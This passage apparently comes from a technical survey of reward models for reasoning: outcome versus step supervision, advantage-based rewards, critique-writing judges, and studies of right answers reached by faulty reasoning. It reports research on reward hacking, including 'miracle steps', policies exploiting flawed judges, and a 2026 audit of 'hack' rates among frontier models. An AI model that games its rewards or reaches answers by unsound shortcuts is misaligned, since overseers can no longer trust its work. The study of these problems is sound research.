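The error is the gap between the new policy's true average reward and the average computed from the fitted step rewards. C is the coverage ratio for single steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". This bound can be used for training only if the records cover every policy the training might produce, although a more cautious method needs coverage only of the best policy.

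Rearranging the formula shows that reaching an error of ε takes at most about H³C/ε² attempts, ignoring the logarithm. In the worst case, any method needs at least about C/ε² attempts, even with step rewards. Outcome supervision is therefore "no harder up to polynomial factors in the horizon", the number of steps, H. Going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the upper limit by 8, whereas a limit that doubled with each added step would grow by a factor of 1,024. But H³ is 8,000 for a 20-step solution, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large practical advantage for step labels. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the factors of H.

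Totals contain enough information, which is surprising because a fitted function could overrate an early step by 0.3, underrate a later one by 0.3, and still match the total. The proof relies on the fact that many routes lead into and out of a frequently visited situation. If the early errors differed from route to route, no single later error could cancel them all, and some totals would not match. The errors before any such situation must therefore be nearly the same on every route into it.

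This argument is much weaker for language models. For them, the situation is usually all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering steps then essentially means covering whole sequences. The theorem still holds, but C may be enormous with either kind of feedback.

The result also extends to pairwise preferences between whole attempts, if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The bound then grows exponentially with the range of possible scores. Most experiments on step scores don't cover pairwise preferences.

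The theorem concerns how many examples a developer needs. It assumes that the recorded totals are accurate, so it does not cover a policy that learns to exploit a flawed judge. It also compares the same reward recorded in two ways, step by step and as a total. In practice the two kinds of supervision often reward different things, as with the cancelled digits in the water tank problem, and no number of final-answer checks would reveal the difference. The theorem weakens the claim that step labels are necessary for efficient learning, but it does not affect the safety argument for them.

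### Progress as a reward

Jia and colleagues also asked which step scores a developer can safely compute from outcomes. Their answer is the advantage function, which measures how much a step changes the expected result:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected total reward if a given policy continues from situation s. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the policy first takes step a and then continues as usual. When only the final answer earns a reward, both are chances of success. If a policy solves a problem half the time from a certain point, and three-quarters of the time after writing one more line, that line has an advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), of +0.25.

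The table compares two attempts at the same problem, with invented numbers.

| | Chance at start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After final step | Sum of chances after each step | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (wrong) | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Attempt B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 (right) | 1.7 | +0.5 |

Attempt A has advantages of +0.4, 0 and −0.9. Attempt B has −0.2, +0.1 and +0.6. Adding up an attempt's advantages cancels the intermediate chances and leaves the final result minus the starting chance. Every attempt at a problem has the same starting chance, so a policy that maximizes total advantage also maximizes right answers. This holds whichever policy supplies the chances, even a poor one.

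Using the chances themselves as rewards is riskier. Attempt A gets the wrong answer but has the higher sum, because it spent two steps in a promising position. Jia and colleagues constructed a case where the best policy for such rewards falls short of the true optimum by at least a third of the maximum reward.

The guarantee for advantages holds only if the developer's estimates of them are accurate across the situations that any policy could reach. This matters for reward hacking because a policy under training may well move towards situations where the estimates are too high.

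### Counting successful completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) popularised a simple way to get step labels from final answers. Peiyi Wang and co-author Zhihong Shao later helped build R1, so DeepSeek's objections came from a team with experience of process reward models.

To label a step, a second model called the completer finishes the solution from that point several times, and a program checks the final answers. The "soft" label is the fraction of completions that are right, so 6 out of 8 gives 0.75. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one completion is right and 0 if none is. Wang, Li and colleagues used hard labels and eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions without human annotators.

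When the resulting reward model picked from one 70-billion-parameter policy's 256 solutions to each MATH problem, 44.5% of its picks were right, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. Training with its step rewards also raised the MATH accuracy of a smaller policy, Mistral-7B, from 28.6% to 33.0%, while training with an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. Both rewards came from learned models, so the training experiment doesn't show whether step rewards would beat a rule that checks the answer.

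The reward model was less useful after the policy had trained on it. Before training, its choices among Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, its choices were right 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the vote. Wang, Li and colleagues suspected that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy. If so, developers would need to keep retraining the reward model, a requirement that Guo and colleagues later complained about.

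Wang, Li and colleagues define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer, which is different from being correct. In the water tank problem, the policy wrongly cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. A completer continuing from there only has to turn 1/4 into 25%, so it will probably succeed 8 times out of 8, which gives the invalid step a perfect score. A correct step can also score badly, for instance if it sets up an equation that the completer cannot solve. The score depends on the completer as well as the step, and a stronger completer might notice and repair a mistake, which would raise the mistaken step's score.

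When people checked 160 steps from school arithmetic problems, the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions. More completions made them less accurate. If a completer reaches the right answer from a wrong step one time in ten, that step has a 34% chance of being labelled correct with four completions and a 57% chance with eight. Soft labels do not have this problem. They came closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew, but reward models trained on them performed about the same as those trained on hard labels.

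### Step scores without completions

Finishing every solution many times takes a lot of compute. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer would be right. They flagged a step as wrong if the predicted chance fell by at least half, for example from 0.8 to 0.3. This caught 90% of arithmetic slips, where the two sides of an equals sign are not equal, with a precision of 85%. Such slips usually make the final answer wrong, but the bad cancellation in the tank problem does not, so it should not lower the predicted chance.

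Implicit process rewards take a more indirect route. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), researchers trained a language model on whole solutions labelled by outcome, then derived step scores from its probabilities:

step score = β · log(probability under the trained model / probability under a reference model)

β is a scaling constant. If training doubled the probability of a step, the step scores about +0.69β, and if training halved it, −0.69β. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithms add up to a score for the whole solution. Training makes this total agree with the outcome labels, and the step scores come free. The researchers used 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. Adding data with step labels brought no further improvement, which supports the view that outcomes are enough, at least for picking right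 answers.

A training method called PRIME uses this idea during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME derives step rewards from outcome labels while the policy trains, and combines them with the outcome rewards. Each new batch of checked answers can update the reward model, which makes retraining much less of a burden. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only when outcomes are either right or wrong. That paper uses the same kind of step score for agents, but trains the reward model on comparisons between two attempts at a task.

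Fresh labels keep the scores up to date but don't change what they measure. A solution that reaches the correct answer of 25% by cancelling digits still counts as a success, so training makes the cancellation more likely and raises its score.

### What the Qwen team learned

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team first trained process reward models with the *Math-Shepherd* recipe, using about 500,000 problems and eight completions per step. These models picked right answers no more often than a majority vote did, and they were much worse at finding errors than a model trained on OpenAI's human labels.

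The team then compared three sources of labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with completions and once with a language-model judge, and took the human labels from PRM800K. They tested each reward model on picking the best of eight answers, and on finding the first wrong step in a solution or confirming that there was none. The score for finding errors, F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

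| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | Finding errors (F1) | Finding errors, hardest problems (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 19.8 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 44.3 |

The model trained on labels from completions was the best at choosing answers, though only by a point, and the worst at detecting errors. The model trained on human labels was the best at detecting errors, with less than a third as much data, but the worst at choosing answers. None of the three models chose answers better than a majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time.

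The Qwen team attribute the reversal to the way best-of-N counts any chosen solution with the right final answer as a success. A reward model that correctly gives a low score to a solution with flawed reasoning but the right answer gains nothing on this test and may do worse. Developers who tune their models on it can end up with something close to an outcome reward model. In four publicly available process reward models, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. When solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, such models are mostly scoring the final answer.

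They were also poor at finding wrong steps in solutions with right answers, the task that matters most for oversight. Among 259 such solutions to very hard problems, a publicly released *Math-Shepherd* model located the error in 14.7%, compared with 28.2% for the model trained on human labels. Two models trained with implicit process rewards located it in about 20%, and their F1 scores on the whole error-finding test were only 31.

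To fix this, the team kept a solution for training only if the completions and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet a reward model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Trained on a larger dataset filtered this way, the team's final 72-billion-parameter model located 64.5% of the errors in the 259 solutions and reached an F1 of 78.3 overall. It had a much smaller advantage in choosing answers, where it was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the team's outcome reward model of the same size.

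Given those last two figures, someone who only wants more right answers could reasonably agree with DeepSeek that step scores aren't worth the trouble. For finding where the reasoning went wrong, the outcome reward model is a poor substitute for a process reward model, with an F1 of 38.9. But the best score in the Qwen team's tests, 87.9, came from OpenAI's o1-mini, which is a general reasoning model rather than a process reward model. The team prompted it to act as a critic.

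## The case for judges that explain their verdicts

Critique-based reward models assess a solution in writing before they give a verdict, much as o1-mini does when it acts as a critic. Their supporters argue that written assessments carry more information than labels, that writing the assessment first makes the score more accurate, and that people can check a written reason but not a bare number.

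A preference label records which of two answers won, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when the winner is predictable. For example, if answer A has a 73% chance of winning, the label carries about 0.84 bits on average. Identifying the first wrong step in a ten-step solution, or reporting that there is none, can carry up to about 3.5 bits, because there are 11 possibilities. A sentence about what went wrong can carry far more.

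Writing also lets the judge do more computation before it scores an answer. An ordinary reward model produces its score in a single pass through the network, however hard the answer is to check. A model that writes first can redo a calculation and use the result. In an example from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month. He also gets Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, as a bundle with 20% off. The solution being judged overlooked the word "each", so it priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and concluded that he saves $42 instead of $34. An ordinary outcome reward model gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while a model that wrote critiques first caught the mistake and gave it 0.0015. The researchers picked this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such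 corrections happen.

Someone who sees only the 0.999 can't tell what the model missed, but anyone can check in a few seconds whether the bundle should cost $16. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that a critique can also suggest how to improve the answer.

Whether a critique adds information depends on who writes it. People who write critiques for the training data include knowledge that their preference labels leave out. A reward model that writes its own critique has only the prompt, the answer and what it learned earlier, so the critique gives it room to reason but no new evidence. A critique can be used to check the verdict only if it is true and the score depends on it.

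### Critiques for human readers

OpenAI researchers first studied model-written critiques as an aid for people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to summarize some aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques, and found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. When the model had written the summaries, labellers found something to criticize 54% of the time alone and 78% of the time with the critiques.

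Labellers who saw the model's critiques might have accepted false criticisms. To test this, the team had people write misleading summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The people who wrote the summaries considered 71% of the criticisms made with the model's help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

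The same models could also estimate whether a summary contained any flaw. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the ability to state a flaw was catching up with this ability to detect one as models grew. Larger models may still detect problems that they do not state, so a judge's explanation may leave out part of what led to its verdict.

OpenAI applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, a critic built from a GPT-4 model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and trained the critic on the reward model's scores.

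Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the code contained a bug ChatGPT had made, and more than 80% of the time when it contained an inserted bug. The human critics had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that an annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second annotators who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the critiques, since the 24% seems to cover only answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem.

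CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trifles much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The team could adjust this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus favoured longer critiques. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims. But McAleese and colleagues did not test whether labels collected with a critic's help produce a better policy, because the experiment would have been too expensive.

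Nobody reads most of the scores that a reward model gives during training, so a critique can improve them only if it helps the reward model and not just a human reader.

### Critiques as extra input

The simplest design leaves the reward model almost unchanged and gives it more to read. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, started with 5,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. They prompted a separate language model to write a short critique of each answer, covering its helpfulness and correctness, and attached the critique to the end of the answer. They then trained a pairwise preference model on the longer texts with the penalty

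−log sigmoid(r(x, y₊, c₊) − r(x, y₋, c₋) − m)

Here x is the prompt, y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected answers, and c₊ and c₋ are their critiques. The margin m is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference, which pushes the two scores further apart. The same critic has to write critiques at test time, so every score requires running a second model.

The team tried six critics and three starting points for the reward model. The table gives RewardBench results for the weakest and strongest critics. RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

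| Reward model built from | Critic | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 20% | 64% | 60% | 55% |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 57% | 49% | 39% | 43% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 70% | 63% | 75% |
| Command 35B base | None | 25% | 69% | 60% | 72% |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 27% | 70% | 59% | 74% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 80% | 69% | 85% |
| Command R 35B | None | 39% | 74% | 75% | 90% |
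| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 34% | 72% | 65% | 75% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 82% | 74% | 87% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques improved both base models' accuracy in every category, and raised the smaller model's accuracy on reasoning by 20 points. Critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat lowered the smaller model's accuracy in three of the four categories. In the fourth category, Chat, its accuracy rose from far below chance to slightly above it. The low Chat scores are mostly due to too little training data, since accuracy in that category reached about 91% when the team trained on 10,000 pairs.

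Command R had already learned from a large amount of preference data. Ye and colleagues describe the improvement for this model as limited, but all six critics made it worse in most categories (Chat, Safety and Reasoning). Four of them improved its results on Chat Hard, where the worse answer has superficial appeal.

The quality of the critics varied a lot. With GPT-4's critiques as the reference, about 63% of the content of Llama 2 7B Chat's critiques was accurate, compared with 77% for Command R+, a larger model. *CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark for critics, found that GPT-4 Turbo hardly ever wrote low-quality critiques, while Llama 2 70B Chat usually did. Yet even a poor critic can evidently help a weaker judge. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, critiques from Llama 2 70B Chat raised the smallest reward model's accuracy on reasoning from 55% to 66%.

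Ye and colleagues estimate that one preference pair with good critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave better results than 200,000 without critiques. Much of that value presumably comes from GPT-4 Turbo's own training. The average advantage from adding Command R+'s critiques had almost disappeared by 200,000 pairs.

They tried to separate the effect of critiques from the effect of borrowing a stronger model's knowledge. When they asked Command R+ to score the answers directly, it got only 7% of the reasoning pairs right, far fewer than the reward models that read its critiques did. But it often gave both answers the same score, which counted as a mistake, so the 7% is a poor measure of what Command R+ knew. Asking it to write a critique before the score raised its accuracy to 37%, partly by breaking those ties.

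### Writing a critique, then scoring

A reward model can also write the critique itself. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024), the model writes a critique and then predicts a score from the answer and the critique. On RewardBench, this design picked the better of two answers more often than ordinary pairwise preference models did, by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 5.84 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

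In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a similar model for questions about images and videos. More than 50 annotators scored and ranked answers and wrote down their reasons. These notes were accurate but terse, so the team had GPT-4o expand them without adding new claims, then used the expanded versions as reference critiques.

The reward model has two output layers on top of one network. One layer writes text and the other produces a score. Training minimizes the sum of two penalties:

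total = critique penalty + scoring penalty

critique penalty = −Σ log P(next token of the reference critique)

scoring penalty = −log sigmoid(r(x, y₊, c₊) − r(x, y₋, c₋))

The first penalty teaches the model to write critiques like the reference ones. The second is the usual preference penalty, except that the scoring layer also takes a critique as input. During training, the input is a reference critique, because the model's own would be poor at first. At test time, the input is the model's own critique, including any mistakes.

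The team tested three versions on pairs from their own dataset.

| Type of question | No critiques | Model's own critiques | Human critiques supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| Long answer | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Short answer | 79% | 71% | 100% |
| Safety | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Video | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| All | 75% | 85% | 93% |

The whole test had only 170 pairs, so the ten-point gain is about 17 pairs. The gain came from long answers and videos, and accuracy fell on short answers and safety. Training on the terse notes, without having GPT-4o expand them, gave 79% accuracy overall.

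The annotators who wrote the human critiques had also ranked the answers, so their critiques come close to revealing the ranking. The last column may therefore overstate how much better critiques could help. This makes the safety row strange, because the model was right only 69% of the time with human critiques, the same as with none. Either the critiques on those questions were uninformative or the scoring layer failed to use them.

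The model also benefited from being tested on familiar material. It beat GPT-4o by 85% to 74% on the team's own pairs, but averaged 50% to GPT-4o's 62% on a second benchmark covering general knowledge, hallucination and reasoning.

### Scores that are part of the text

A third design removes the scoring layer, and the model writes its verdict as text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained what they call generative verifiers to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes". In the basic version, the model answers at once. In the fuller version, it writes a step-by-step critique first, and it can write several:

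score = (1/K) × Σ P("Yes" given the problem, the solution and critique i)

Suppose three critiques of a flawed solution lead to probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.90 that it is correct. The third critique missed the mistake, but the average is 0.34, so the solution still gets a low score. The team normally used 32 critiques per solution.

The training critiques came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was given a problem, a solution to check and another solution known to reach the right answer. Critiques were kept only if their verdict was correct. Without the second solution, many of the kept critiques were poor, because a guessed verdict is right half the time.

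This way of choosing critiques has the same weakness as other labels based on final answers. In the water tank problem, the filter would discard a critique that rejected the solution because of the cancelled digits, since its verdict would count as "wrong", but would keep for training a critique that overlooked the bad step and answered "Yes".

The baseline here is an outcome reward model, not a pairwise preference model. The basic version, which gives its verdict in words without writing a critique, did about as well as an ordinary outcome model or slightly better, so most of the benefit came from writing the critique. The team trained both the critique-writing model and the outcome model only on grade-school problems, then had them select from solutions to harder ones. The critique-writing model chose a right answer to 56.1% of college mathematics questions, compared with 53.0% for the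 outcome model. The figures were 53.5% and 50% in abstract algebra, and 91.1% and 90.6% in elementary mathematics. The paper's abstract gives a larger improvement in abstract algebra, from 37.9% to 53.5%, because it compares against the policy's accuracy when no reward model selects among its answers.

On competition problems, the critique-writing verifier needed about five solutions to match the outcome model's best-of-32 result, or 6.4 times fewer. At 32 critiques per solution, that takes 160 critiques, while the outcome model scores each of its 32 solutions once. Whether the verifier saves computing depends on how much computing it takes to generate each solution.

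*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which extends the approach to requests that have no single right answer. The model reads a request and any number of answers, writes criteria suited to the request, criticizes each answer by them, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5% when the model didn't write criteria.

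In the first stage of training, the team sampled critiques from an existing model, discarded those with wrong verdicts, and fine-tuned on the rest. To get usable examples for difficult cases, they sometimes told the existing model which answer was best, but it then tended to take shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. In the second stage, they used GRPO with a reward of +1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 if it did not. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a critique full of false claims can still receive +1.

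DeepSeek-GRM gets a more precise score by judging the same answers several times and adding up the scores. A single judgment may give two answers 7 each, but four judgments might give the first answer 7, 6, 8 and 7 and the second 7, 7, 7 and 6, for totals of 28 and 27. The criteria can also differ between judgments, so the total reflects more than one idea of what makes a good answer.

The table shows what each design might produce for the solution that says Tim saves $42. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues report the values 0.999 and 0.0015, and the other outputs are invented.

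| Design | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome reward model | None | 0.999 |
| Critique as extra input | A separate model writes: "The answer is clear but misprices the bundle." | −0.8 |
| Critique, then scoring layer | The reward model writes: "The bundle costs $16, not $8." | −1.4 |
| Generative verifier | A check of each step, ending in "No" | 0.0015, averaged over 32 critiques |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Criteria such as "correct arithmetic", a critique, and "Score: 2" | 9 out of 40, summed over four judgments |

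### One base model, several designs

Studies of single designs use different models and data, so their gains are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore trained several designs from the same 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2, with compatible data and settings. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, two parts of the PPE benchmark (one consisting of tasks with checkable answers), and RMB, a broader benchmark.

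| Design | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only (Bradley–Terry) | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Critique, then scoring layer | 82.0% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.0% | 71.0% |

On average, the critique-then-score design did no better than the ordinary pairwise preference model, so the gain of about five points in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* did not carry over to this set-up. DeepSeek-GRM had a small average lead, with large gains on RewardBench and RMB but losses on both parts of PPE.

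The loss of 6.9 points on checkable answers counts against the claim that writing helps a judge find mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model wasn't good enough at reasoning to check these answers thoroughly, and that score-only models pick up hidden features of right and wrong answers. They found that longer reasoning or a reference answer reduced the problem. If they are right, explaining a verdict helps a judge only when it can do the checking that the explanation describes. Hidden features are also a less reliable basis for a score than actual checking, because a policy may learn to imitate them.

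Making 32 judgments instead of one raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by 3.1 points when the model sampled its words with some randomness. But a single judgment without randomness was already two points more accurate than a single random one, so the gain over the best single judgment was only 1.1 points. Adding a second model that predicted which judgments were right, and discarded the less promising half, brought average accuracy to 72.8%. Generating written judgments is slow, and Liu and colleagues say this prevents large-scale use of such judges during reinforcement learning.

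The critique-then-score model gained only 0.3 points from eight judgments. Its critiques varied widely between judgments, but its scores hardly changed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that sampling several critiques didn't help their model and could make it worse, which they blamed on the occasional inaccurate critique. The nearly constant scores are a bad sign for oversight because they suggest that the scoring layer's output depended little on the critique. A person could then refute every point in a critique without finding the reason for the score.

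These accuracy figures come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are more useful for comparing designs than for judging how accurate the best current judges are. They also count only verdicts, and a judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges with critiques from people, measures the reasons as well. GPT-5.5 turns a person's written feedback on two answers into a checklist, normally of three to seven points. It then matches the claims in the judge's critique to the checklist, using each point at most once:

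F1 = 2M / (a + h)

F1 is 2M/(a + h), where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims the judge made, and h is the number of points on a person's checklist. If a judge makes six claims and three of them fully match points on a four-point checklist, F1 is 6/10, or 0.6. F1 falls when a judge pads its critique with extra claims, but it also falls when the judge identifies a real flaw the person missed.

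## Do rewards for right answers teach bad reasoning?

Scoring each step would give developers little extra oversight if rewards for right answers already produced sound reasoning. The 2022 DeepMind study found faulty reasoning behind some right answers, but it covered only school arithmetic, and its raters often disagreed. Later studies cover stronger models and harder problems, and many call a right answer with faulty reasoning a false positive because a check of the final answer accepts it.

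### Six ways to be right by accident

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems, mostly from competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways the solutions had reached right answers through bad reasoning. Four doctoral students read the solutions, revised the list, and applied 131 labels of six types.

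| Type | Example | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests three cases and declares a rule for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writes the right result after working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
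| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A solution that doesn't rule out x = 0 is incomplete, and a teacher might take off a point, but a miracle step gives the reader no reason to believe the answer.

The annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of the policy's 403 right answers, or 38%. Studies that used language models as judges found similar rates. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which used Claude as the judge, reported flawed reasoning in 26% of right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported it in 20% to 40% of right answers from three models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

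To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the policy answer problems without any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the policy's 64 for 83% of problems where it had written a miracle step, compared with 63% for other false positives. Mang and colleagues think the policy had probably memorized some answers during pretraining, but they call the link with miracle steps a correlation.

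### Which rewards pay for a jump

One of their examples uses a problem from AIME 2024. A town has 900 residents, all of whom own candy hearts. Of these, 195 also own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. 437 people own exactly two of the four things, and 234 own exactly three. How many own all four?

The four totals add up to 2,024. This sum counts each resident once for every thing they own, so taking away the extra counts must leave 900:

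2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 900, which gives x = 73

The model wrote 3,600 on the right-hand side instead of 900. It solved this equation correctly and got x = −827, a negative number of people. On the next line it wrote x = 73.

| Reward | What this solution earns |
|---|---|
| Rule that checks the answer | Full reward |
| Outcome reward model | Probably close to full reward, since it learned from such checks |
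| Step scores learned from human labels | Credit up to the wrong equation, then little or none |
| Step scores learned from completions | Possibly high scores throughout, if the completer also remembers 73 |
| Progress reward (advantage) | A large reward for the jump itself |
| Rubric score | A few points for the strategy, but none for the equation or the jump |

Two of the rewards for individual steps could therefore encourage the jump. If the policy has a 40% chance of success after writing −827, the line "x = 73" raises that chance to 100% and receives an advantage of +0.6. Step rewards discourage miracle steps only if they measure whether each step is valid.

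### Training on a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a rubric reward model. For each problem, Gemini wrote a 10-point rubric that accepted any valid method but required the links and checks that false positives leave out. Gemini then scored sample solutions by these rubrics, and a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base learned to write an analysis and predict the score. Its own reward in training was

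1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

so predicting 7 when Gemini had given 4 earned 0.7. The result is a critique-based reward model that assesses the whole process but gives one score for the solution, not one for each step.

They trained a new policy on these scores, with the same starting model, problems and settings as the policy trained on answers.

| Measure | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
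|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| The same, counting only solutions whose working Gemini accepted | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps found by Gemini | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions found by Gemini | 232 | 113 |
| Irrelevant errors found by Gemini | 67 | 118 |
| Right answers in the sample that people checked | 403 | 457 |
| Of these, unsound according to people | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |

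The 71% fall in miracle steps is the paper's headline result, but the last row is much less impressive. The rubric policy produced 53 more sound solutions than the other policy, but the same number of unsound ones. The error counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that the rubric reward could not have corrected them. Gemini was also stricter than the annotators, rejecting 93 of the 555 right answers that they considered sound.

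Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged most of the results. A rubric from a much stronger model contains knowledge about how to solve the problem, while an answer check shows only whether the answer is right. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of using a rubric from the benefit of learning from a stronger model.

### Guessing on hard science questions

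Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in much larger models. They call a solution a hack if search, guessing or recall replaces the derivation that the question was meant to test. In one chemistry question, the model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that thallium makes up 81% of its mass, and stopped without calculating the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. They counted a solution to a similar question as clean, in which a model first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the other candidates.

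Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. Ren and colleagues used some of these labels to adjust the prompts of three language models, which then voted on 3,528 solutions to olympiad-level and research-level questions. No model voted on its own solutions.

| Model | Right answers | Hacks among all solutions | Hacks among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
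| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

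On easy questions, the auditors flagged 2.2% of solutions. On hard ones, they missed 39% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore regard their rates as lower bounds. This is less certain for models with the lowest rates, because they have more clean solutions for the auditors to flag by mistake.

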